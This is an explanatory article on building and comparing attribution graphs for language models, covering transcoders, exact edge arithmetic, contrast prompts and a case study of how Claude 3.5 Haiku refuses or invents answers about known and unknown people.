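# Comparing attribution graphs of correct and failing prompts

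## Attribution graphs and how they are built

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model to one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt's text, concepts active inside the model and candidate outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, use these graphs to explain individual answers. They also compare the graph for a prompt that the model handles well with the graph for a closely matched prompt on which it fails, hoping to find where the two computations diverge.

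Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about any such person, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so it named one. The same model answers "basketball" when asked in a chat which sport Michael Jordan plays. The correct answer and the invented one look alike from the outside, so researchers compare the graphs to find where the internal paths differ. Whatever links the name to the sport in Jordan's case may be absent in Batkin's, or present but too weak to matter.

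*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace such paths using transcoders, the sparse stand-in networks described below. The current form of the method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which Anthropic published in March 2025 alongside the case studies on Haiku. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a free library that draws the graphs for models with public weights.

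### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. At every token position it carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to the current one, in proportions that researchers call the attention pattern. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information within each position by means of many simple units, its neurons. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to it:

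$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. Since everything enters the stream by addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of contributions from the embedding and all earlier parts, and one can ask how much each contributed.

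A single MLP neuron tends to activate on many unrelated inputs, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a graph of neurons is hard to read. Attribution graphs instead use features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often represent a recognisable concept, such as a particular athlete or the first letter of an acronym.

### Transcoders

Features come from a transcoder, a sparse network that researchers train to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. The per-layer version has one transcoder for each MLP layer and computes

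$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the true output $y$. The vector $z$ holds one activation per feature. It is much longer than $x$, often by a factor of 32 or more, and almost all its entries are zero on any given token. The function $f$ can be a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, a JumpReLU, which zeroes values below some positive threshold, or a Top-k function, which zeroes all but the $k$ largest values. Each feature has an encoder vector, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is scaled by the activation and added to the output. In the original method of Dunefsky and colleagues, training minimises the squared error $\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2$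 plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty keeps most features inactive.

People assign meanings to features only after this training, by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active and the output tokens that its decoder vector promotes. In a blind test on 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41, a possible one in 8 and none in 1.

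Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The activations $a^{\ell}$ correspond to $z$ above. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ now sums the contributions of features from every layer up to and including $\ell$, with a separate decoder matrix for each layer.

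Using a cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length from input to output of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features of the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually over many layers, the graph does not show this.

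Cross-layer transcoders are larger than per-layer ones. For a model of $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, so a 16-layer model needs 136, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training has nevertheless become less demanding. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors.

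Transcoder features may not all reflect the model's own computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both line up with the same neuron in the original MLP layer. These copies are a minority of all features but account for roughly half of the feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP layer's computation less well, though they did pick out many fine-grained concepts that no single neuron isolates. When a feature appears in the graph of a successful prompt but not in that of a failing one, the significance of that difference depends partly on whether a second transcoder, trained from scratch on the same model, would also contain the feature.

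### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The rest of the network, including attention, is unchanged. Run on its own, the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. They had limited these to prompts where the original predicts the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Small errors compound because errors in one layer alter the input to the next.

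A copy of the model that goes wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the three steps in detail.

They first put the transcoders in place of the MLP layers, as before. Next they run the original model on the prompt, record what each MLP layer really produced at each position, and work out what the transcoder missed:

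$$e = y - \hat{y}$$

They add this error term back as a constant, so that the transcoder output and the error together exactly equal the original output. In the third step, they fix the attention pattern and the normalisation factor at the values recorded in the original run. The model divides the residual stream by the normalisation factor before each part of a layer to control the stream's size.

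On this one prompt, every activation and every logit of the local replacement model now equals that of the original. This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement's responses to changes match the original's, which has to be measured by experiment. Changing one name in the prompt changes the error terms, attention patterns and normalisation factors, so graphs of two different prompts always describe different local replacement models, with the same transcoders but different constants.

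### Why direct effects are linear

A direct effect is the effect of one node on another along routes that pass through no third feature. Suppose a feature $s$ is active in an early layer. It adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. This contribution can reach a later feature $t$ by staying in the stream, where the only change is that other vectors are added to it. It can also pass through attention, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between two positions. Normally that weight depends on what is in the stream, so doubling the contribution would not simply double the result. Holding the attention pattern constant makes the result proportional to the contribution. Normalisation likewise becomes linear when the number it divides by is held constant instead of depending on the vector.

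The MLP layers, the main source of nonlinearity in the model, no longer lie on any direct route because transcoder features replace them. Whatever passes through a feature counts as an effect of that feature's node. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that each feature applies to its summed input.

This is why *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) can describe the edges as exact. Earlier methods estimated them from gradients through the nonlinear layers or by switching features off one at a time. The edges are exact only given the fixed quantities. A graph includes the information that attention moved between positions, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to those positions.

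### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node represents one feature at one position where it is active. Error nodes represent the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them. Output nodes represent the logits of likely next tokens. The circuit-tracer library includes the most likely tokens until they make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

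An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a receiving node $t$, which is always a feature or an output, and its weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in $t$'s input for each unit of that activation. With per-layer transcoders,

$$w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $d_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and the matrix $J$ sums all the linear paths between them. A cross-layer transcoder requires summing this expression over every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ takes its input. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their vectors replace $a_s d_s$.

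For two features at the same token position, the direct path along the residual stream has a weight equal to the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this weight is the same for every prompt. Ignoring normalisation, that part of an edge can therefore differ between two prompts only because the source is more active in one of them. The part that runs through attention can also differ because the attention pattern changes.

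Adding up everything that arrives at a feature gives its input before the threshold:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The term $b_t$ stands for any biases. Ameisen and colleagues write their transcoder without biases, and so do Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which states the same sum for a model that takes images as well as text. Because the graph includes error nodes, the edges and the bias together account for all of a feature's input, even if some edges start from nodes that nobody can interpret.

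A small example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Feature P stands for Michael Jordan and has activation 4.0. Feature Q stands for talk of sport and has activation 2.0. Both feed feature T, which stands for basketball and has a bias of −0.5 and a threshold of 1.0. Let the weights be 0.5 from P to T and 0.3 from Q to T. Then

$$A_{P\to T} = 4.0 \times 0.5 = 2.0, \qquad A_{Q\to T} = 2.0 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

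$$h_T = -0.5 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.1$$

This is above the threshold, so T is active at 2.1. If the prompt instead contains an unknown name, P is inactive and Q is unchanged. The input to T falls to −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and T becomes inactive too. Since the graph shows only active features, P and T are both missing from the second graph. The edge from Q to T is also missing, although Q's activation and its weight to T are the same as before. The second graph therefore has two fewer nodes and two fewer edges than the first, all because of a single change.

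Real graphs are far larger. With about a hundred active features at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers start at a target, usually an output token but sometimes a single feature or the difference between two tokens, and work backwards. Each backward pass through the network yields all the edges into one node, so Hanna and Ameisen trace back from at most the 7,500 most influential features, which takes a minute or two on a 14-billion-parameter model. A pruning step then removes the weaker nodes and edges before anyone reads the graph.

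### Supernodes and interventions

Several features in a graph often have nearly the same role. To make the graph easier to read, researchers group these features by hand into a supernode, which they treat as one node. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. They found two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Jordan and runs through features for basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit.

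The grouping takes judgement. One member of the Jordan supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, but the researchers kept it because it served the same purpose on this prompt. They also tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, and the usual test is an intervention: changing a feature's activation in the original model and observing what follows. If $z$ holds the recorded activations and $z'$ the altered ones, Hanna and Ameisen add

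$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to the output of the corresponding MLP layer and let the model run on. Setting a feature to zero removes it, a multiple of its old value strengthens it, and a negative value pushes against it. In the Jordan example, suppressing either the Jordan supernode or the "sport" supernode had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller one on the other supernode, as one would expect of two parallel paths.

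Such tests vary in strength. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their interventions. For each supernode, they report the range of layers in which suppression worked best, which biases the results towards showing an effect. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, they must alter it over a range of layers, and they block all indirect effects within that range. Lindsey and colleagues point out that direct effects inside the range agree with the graph automatically, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a model whose MLP layers had been replaced with transcoders, which tests the replacement more than the original.

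Interventions can also test whether a difference between correct and failing prompts contributes to the failure. Hanna and Ameisen gave models of the open Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got it right, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often wrote "a". When these mid-sized models failed on an "an" prompt, far fewer features for the upcoming noun were active than when they succeeded. Multiplying the activations of such features by five on failed prompts made "an" much more probable, but doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. Amplifying the noun features had almost no effect on prompts where "a" was correct.

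## Choosing the two prompts and lining up their graphs

A difference between two graphs points to the cause of a failure only if the prompts are otherwise similar. When the prompts differ in topic, wording and length, nearly all their features differ too, and researchers can't tell which difference is related to the failure. So before comparing graphs, they choose a contrast pair, pick a target for each graph and match corresponding nodes across the two graphs.

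### Three kinds of contrast pair

The Jordan and Batkin prompts are matched prompts that contain the same question about a sport and differ only in the name, so features for sport and for the form of the answer should be active in both. But the names differ in several ways. The model has no information about Batkin, and Batkin is also a rarer string of letters that may take up more tokens than Jordan. Separating these properties requires several pairs with different names, because the accidental differences between two names are unlikely to recur in every pair.

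It also helps to know how much two graphs differ when nothing has gone wrong. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The first graph had features for Texas and the second had features for California, as expected from the change of city. If the model failed on a city in another state, the relevant question would be whether features for that state were active, because the absence of Texas features would not explain the failure.

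A researcher can instead keep the prompt and compare two sampled answers to it. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. But at the first token where the answers differ, the model's computation is the same for both. The model computes its logits from the text so far, and a separate procedure then draws a token. Because the text up to that point is identical, one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to logits) gives the probabilities of both tokens, with the same activations, attention patterns and error terms. Before pruning, the two graphs have the same features and the same edges between them, and only the target can differ. If a feature appears in only one graph, that is because pruning keeps different nodes for different targets. From the next token onwards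 the texts and forward passes differ, but by then the model is already continuing from its own mistake.

Finding the token where a long answer went wrong takes work. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for this token in 926 failures of small Qwen-3 models on four standard benchmarks. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two of them agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, since differences in numerical precision alone can shift logits by about 0.5. Only about a fifth of the failures met all the conditions, ranging from 17% on long agent tasks to 41% on mathematics problems. Results from such pairs apply to failures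 that clearly depend on one token, and most of these failures did not.

The last kind of pair consists of a correct and an incorrect step from similar pieces of reasoning, such as two additions with a carry, one of which the model gets wrong. The steps share only the type of operation, and the numbers, wording and preceding text can all differ. The researcher must also decide which token of each step to trace from. Individual features seldom correspond across such steps, but researchers can still compare overall properties of the graphs, such as how many nodes they have or how concentrated the influence is. They need many examples of both correct and incorrect steps for this comparison.

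One can also keep the text constant and change the model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained sparse networks to reproduce only the difference between a mathematics model's MLP layers and those of a version fine-tuned for long reasoning. Each feature in these networks represents something that fine-tuning changed. Their graphs helped explain why the fine-tuned model writes "wait" so often, but this kind of comparison does not show why a single model succeeds on one prompt and fails on another.

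### Choosing the target

An attribution graph explains one number, which the researcher chooses. On a failing prompt, tracing back from the token the model produced shows what supported the wrong answer. Tracing back from the right token shows what support the right answer had, even though the model didn't produce it. Tracing back from the right token's logit minus the wrong token's shows what raised one relative to the other.

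The difference is often the most useful of the three because a logit means little on its own. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gap between two logits, by contrast, fixes the relative probability of the two tokens:

$$\ell_r - \ell_w = \ln\frac{p_r}{p_w}$$

Here $r$ is the right token and $w$ is the wrong one. A gap of 1 means $r$ is about 2.7 times as likely as $w$.

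The edges to this target are easy to compute. The model obtains each logit by dividing the final residual stream by the normalisation factor $n$ and taking the dot product with a learned vector for the token, $u_r$ or $u_w$. Let $c_s$ be what a source node $s$ adds to the final stream along linear paths. With $n$ fixed,

$$A_{s\to r-w} = \frac{c_s^{\top}(u_r-u_w)}{n} = \frac{c_s^{\top}u_r}{n}-\frac{c_s^{\top}u_w}{n} = A_{s\to r}-A_{s\to w}$$

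The edge to the difference equals the difference between the two edges. If $n$ could vary, it would depend on $c_s$, and the contributions of different nodes would no longer be additive.

Suppose a feature for sport adds 1.5 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football", while a feature for Michael Jordan adds 0.9 to the logit of "basketball" and −0.3 to that of "football". If we trace from the "basketball" logit minus the "football" logit, the sport feature's edge is 0 because it helps both answers equally, and the Michael Jordan feature's edge is 1.2. Tan and colleagues trace from a logit difference for this reason, although they subtract the right token's logit from the wrong token's, which reverses every sign. They compute edges with layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no transcoder and can handle agent tasks averaging about 12,000 tokens. They found the results informative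 for some failures but not for others.

The cancellation is exact only for direct edges. Suppose a feature equally strengthens one feature that promotes "basketball" and another that promotes "football". The two paths end in edges of opposite sign, so the feature's net effect on the difference may be zero. But Ameisen and colleagues define influence using the absolute values of edges, so the two paths add up and the feature can stay in the pruned graph.

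Subtracting one output from another can cancel the influences that explain the mistake. In the Batkin case, the mistake was naming a sport at all. Tracing from "pickleball" minus "basketball" would explain why the model chose one sport over the other, but would leave out most of what led it to name a sport. It would be better to compare "pickleball" with the first word of an answer in which the model admits it doesn't know.

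The target should also be the same for both prompts. If both prompts have the same two candidate answer tokens, one logit difference works for both graphs. With Dallas and Oakland, the correct answers are different tokens, so the two targets match only in their role as the capital of the state in question. Part of the difference between the final edges then comes from the tokens' own vectors rather than from how the model processed the prompt.

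For failures that are not a choice between two tokens, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the logit with the score of a linear probe, a direction $\theta$ in the residual stream that researchers have found to indicate some concept. The score is $\theta^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer. The graph is built as before and shows which features made the concept detectable on that prompt.

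By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library traces from the most likely tokens and weights each by its probability when deciding which nodes to keep. That suits a successful prompt better than a failing one, where the right token may have a probability of 2% and so contribute little to the choice of nodes. Users can also trace from other functions of the logits, including the difference between two or more of them. The package page for version 0.5.0, which comes from a fork (a separate copy of the code), lists a notebook on using specific logits or directions as targets, and supported models up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the library could also load Top-k transcoders. The package page lists no command for subtracting one graph from another,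 so researchers have to line up the two graphs themselves.

### Matching the nodes

Both graphs use the same transcoders, so a feature number in a given layer refers to the same learned unit in both graphs. When the prompts have the same number of tokens, two nodes correspond if they share a layer, a feature number and a position.

This rule fails when the prompts differ in length. If Jordan is one token and Batkin is two, every later word in the Batkin prompt is one position later, and matching by position number would pair "plays" in the Jordan prompt with the second token of Batkin. The simplest remedy is to choose names with the same number of tokens. Otherwise, researchers can match positions by role, pairing the last token of one name with the last token of the other, and "plays" with "plays". They can also add up the edges from all the tokens of each name and compare the totals, because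 the edges into a node are additive, but the totals don't show which token of the name mattered.

Restricting the comparison to features active in both graphs would discard the ones most likely to explain a failure. In the Jordan and Batkin study, as Ameisen and colleagues describe, the researchers kept every feature that was active on at least one prompt of a pair. A feature that is inactive on one prompt has zero activation and zero outgoing edges there, but its incoming edges may not be zero, because something may have held it below its threshold. Such inactive features matter a great deal when the model makes up an answer, but an ordinary graph omits them, so researchers have to add them by hand. A feature can also be missing because it fell just below a pruning cut-off, so researchers should check its activation before counting it as inactive.

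Even with the positions matched, different features can have the same role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. Matching by feature number would therefore show one "during" feature disappearing between two prompts and another appearing, even though the model may have done much the same thing both times.

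Researchers can avoid this problem by matching supernodes, which are groups of features, instead of single features. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, the Texas group corresponds to the California group, since both represent the state that contains the city. Hanna and colleagues tested this correspondence on the Dallas prompt by multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and inserting the California features at ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely next word changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. The California features could therefore take over the role of the Texas ones, though only at activations far beyond their normal range.

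Ameisen and colleagues compute the weight of an edge between supernodes as a weighted average over the members of the receiving group, in which a member counts for more if more of its input comes from outside the group. This works well for drawing a diagram, but the averages do not add up to a feature's total input. Summing the original edges from each source group into one receiving feature is better for exact accounting.

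### Grouping features by how they respond to other prompts

Grouping features by hand is slow and can introduce bias, because a researcher who knows which prompt failed may unintentionally group features differently in the two graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces this judgement with fixed rules based on how each feature responds to other prompts. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, similar in structure but different in content. The researchers then run these probes through the model being studied and record where each feature is most active, how consistently, and on how many different tokens.

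Threshold rules then assign the feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relation such as "containing", or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

One feature in layer 20 shows why several prompts are necessary. On the Dallas prompt it is active at the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it is also active at "the" and "as", and "capital" comes next at all of these positions. The rules classify it as a feature that promotes "capital".

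On the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had placed 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by suppressing the features for one entity, amplifying those for another and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. Over 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, the answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for features chosen only for their high influence and 0.7% for random sets with the same number of features in each layer. On a smaller test that allowed comparison with the human grouping, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38. On other subjects, the success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tried seven combinations of groups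 for each pair and searched for an intervention strength that worked.

Each of these groups belongs to a stage of the question: the item named, the intermediate step or the answer. Both prompts in a contrast pair have the same stages, so groups can be matched across the two graphs by stage. If the intermediate stage is empty in the failing graph, the model may have skipped that step, or the rules may have failed to recognise its features. Someone has to check for the second possibility by reading the ungrouped features. All the swaps were between questions built on one template, so they support matching groups across closely matched prompts much more than across loosely similar steps of reasoning.

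*ADAG* (2026) also groups units by behaviour, but based on which inputs affect each unit and which outputs it affects across a whole dataset. It formed 64 clusters on a set of questions about capitals. Because the clusters are defined over the dataset rather than for each prompt, they can be used for both graphs in a pair without further matching.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model proposes groups from the 50 most influential features of a graph. The model is instructed to prefer two narrow groups to one vague one and not to group features by grammar or sentence structure. Two graphs labelled separately could get different groups for the same role, and if the failure is grammatical, the features responsible might remain ungrouped. Labelling the features of both graphs together would at least ensure that they share the same groups.

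### Splitting the change in an edge

Once the nodes correspond, each edge has one value on the correct prompt and another on the failing prompt. Since an edge is activation times weight, $A = a\,w$, either factor can change. Writing c for the correct prompt and f for the failing one, the change is

$$\Delta A = a_{\text{f}}w_{\text{f}} - a_{\text{c}}w_{\text{c}}$$

Adding and subtracting the mixed products $a_{\text{f}}w_{\text{c}}$ and $a_{\text{c}}w_{\text{f}}$ in equal shares turns this into

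$$\Delta A = (a_{\text{f}}-a_{\text{c}})\,\frac{w_{\text{c}}+w_{\text{f}}}{2} \;+\; \frac{a_{\text{c}}+a_{\text{f}}}{2}\,(w_{\text{f}}-w_{\text{c}})$$

The first term is the change in activation times the mean weight, and the second is the mean activation times the change in weight. This split is exact. The decoder and encoder vectors are the same for every prompt, so the weight can change only through attention and normalisation.

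Suppose that a feature P inhibits a feature T. On the correct prompt P has activation 4 and the weight is −0.5, so the edge is −2.0. On the failing prompt P has activation 1 and the weight is −0.6, so the edge is −0.6. The inhibition has weakened by 1.4:

$$\Delta A = (1-4)(-0.55) + (2.5)(-0.1) = 1.65 - 0.25 = 1.4$$

The drop in P's activation accounts for +1.65. The connection became slightly stronger on the failing prompt, which offset 0.25 of that. A researcher should therefore trace back from P to find out why it was less active. If most of the difference had come from the connection, tracing back from P would have been of little use, because the cause would lie in attention or normalisation, which the graph treats as fixed.

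The split also helps to predict the effect of an intervention. With attention and normalisation fixed, restoring P's activation to 4 on the failing prompt would make the edge −2.4 instead of returning it to −2.0, because the weight there is still −0.6. *Attribution Patching* describes an older technique that estimates how such a replacement would affect the final output. It multiplies the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient from the failing run. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations at once, but it assumes that the output responds linearly to each change. The edge formula doesn't need that assumption because it covers only one direct connection.

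Using the mean is a convention. With the correct prompt as the reference point, the same change splits into 1.5 from activation, −0.4 from weight and 0.3 from both changing together. The mean divides that 0.3 equally between the other two. This gives odd results when the source is inactive on one prompt. If P had an activation of 0 on the failing prompt, the edge would change by +2.0, which the formula splits into +2.2 from activation and −0.2 from weight. The −0.2 reflects a change in a connection that contributed nothing on the failing prompt, so in such cases it is clearer to report only that the source was inactive.

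The changes in all the edges into a feature add up to the change in its input. Subtracting the sum $h_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s\to t}$ for one prompt from the same sum for the other gives

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_s \Delta A_{s\to t}$$

The feature's own bias is the same on both prompts and cancels. If the model or its transcoders have other biases that reach the feature through attention or normalisation, their contribution can change and needs its own term. The sum must include every source present in either graph before pruning, error nodes among them. Continuing the invented example, T might receive the following inputs, with no bias:

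| Source | Correct prompt | Failing prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Other features | +1.2 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Token embeddings | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Error nodes | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Total input to T | −0.2 | +1.7 | +1.9 |

If T's threshold is 1.0, T is inactive on the correct prompt and active on the failing one. The weaker inhibition from P is the largest reason, but 0.6 of the 1.9 change comes from error nodes, which the graph doesn't explain. An analysis that left them out would account for only 1.3 of the change and might overstate P's role.

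The same equation holds when the target is the logit difference between the same two tokens on both prompts, so researchers can use it to divide up the whole change in the model's preference. For a feature, however, the equation describes the input, not the activation. T's input rises by 1.9, but its activation rises by only 1.7, from 0, because the threshold keeps the activation at 0 while the input is negative. A small change in input can also switch a feature on or off if the input was already close to the threshold.

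## Known entities, refusals and made-up answers

A language model hallucinates when it presents made-up information as fact. Lindsey and colleagues trace this to pretraining, the long first stage of training, which rewards a model for guessing the most likely continuation of any text. This is why Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Fine-tuning, a later stage, trains the model to act as an assistant that says when it doesn't know something. When the researchers asked the model in chat format to name Batkin's sport in one word, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

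If the model tends to guess, a mechanism learned in fine-tuning must prevent it from doing so. The researchers used attribution graphs to look for this mechanism and then to work out why it sometimes fails.

### The refusal about Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the first token of the apology and found two competing paths. On one, features for sport activate features that promote the name of a sport, pushing the model towards a guess. On the other, a group of can't-answer features promotes the words "I apologize". These features are also active in other texts where an assistant disputes the premise of a question or admits it lacks the information to answer. The can't-answer path had the larger effect, so the model refused.

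The can't-answer features receive much of their input from features that are active on almost any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The rest comes from unknown-name features, which respond to unfamiliar names. The individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both activate these.

From this pattern the researchers inferred that the can't-answer features are on by default in any chat, and that the unknown-name features are on by default whenever a name appears. This fits the model's behavior on the two Batkin prompts. The sentence that ended in "pickleball" was plain text with no chat format, so the can't-answer features would have lacked their main input. But a single graph shows only where the input came from on one prompt, and establishing a default also requires knowing what happens when the model does answer.

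### What changes for Michael Jordan

The researchers therefore asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". Both responses are correct, since the model should refuse the question about Batkin, so the pair compares two successes. It shows how the model separates questions it can answer from questions it can't, and so where to look when it mistakes one for the other.

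For the Michael Jordan prompt, they traced the graph back from the can't-answer features instead of the output. These features were all inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. Two groups of features inhibited them: known-entity features, which are active when the model recognises someone or something it has learned about, and known-answer features, which seem to represent knowing the answer to a question. Features for Michael Jordan activated both groups.

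An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt, traced back from "Basketball", leaves out inactive features and the edges into them, so it would have missed all this. It explains why the model chose basketball over football, but not why it answered at all.

A small change in the known-entity features would not reveal the link either, because a can't-answer feature well below its threshold stays at zero when its input rises slightly. The link matters only for a larger change, such as removing the known-entity features altogether. Some invented numbers for one can't-answer feature, with a threshold of 1.0 and no bias, show the difference:

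| Input to the can't-answer feature | Batkin | Jordan | Jordan with known-entity and known-answer features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-format features | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Unknown-name features | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0.0 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Total input | +2.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Activation | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The feature's activation is zero in the Jordan column, so the feature would be absent from the graph. But it receives as much input from the chat format as it does for Batkin, and it would be active if nothing inhibited it.

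It is hard to know which inactive features to examine, because the transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features and nearly all of them are inactive on any given prompt, usually for no interesting reason. A researcher can narrow the search to the features in the Batkin graph that contributed to the refusal, check the activation of each one on the Jordan prompt, and add the inactive ones to the Jordan graph. Their incoming edges are as easy to compute as any others, because a feature has an encoder vector whether or not it is active.

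This comparison only works if someone has thought of a suitable second prompt. A feature that the model suppresses on both prompts remains hidden. One could instead switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive ones become active, but that takes a separate run of the model for every feature tested.

### Interventions in both directions

If recognising an entity prevents a refusal, activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt should produce a made-up answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they instead inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". This is weaker evidence, since it happened only some of the time and the replies indicated doubt rather than outright refusal, though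 the request for a one-word answer may have left little room for an apology.

Most of their experiments on the can't-answer and unknown-name features also matched the graphs' predictions, but some did not. Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, although these features promote the can't-answer features on the Batkin prompt. The researchers listed this result as unexpected. Inhibition from the known-entity features might explain it. In the invented example, adding the 0.8 from the unknown-name features to Jordan's total of −0.6 gives only 0.2, still below the threshold.

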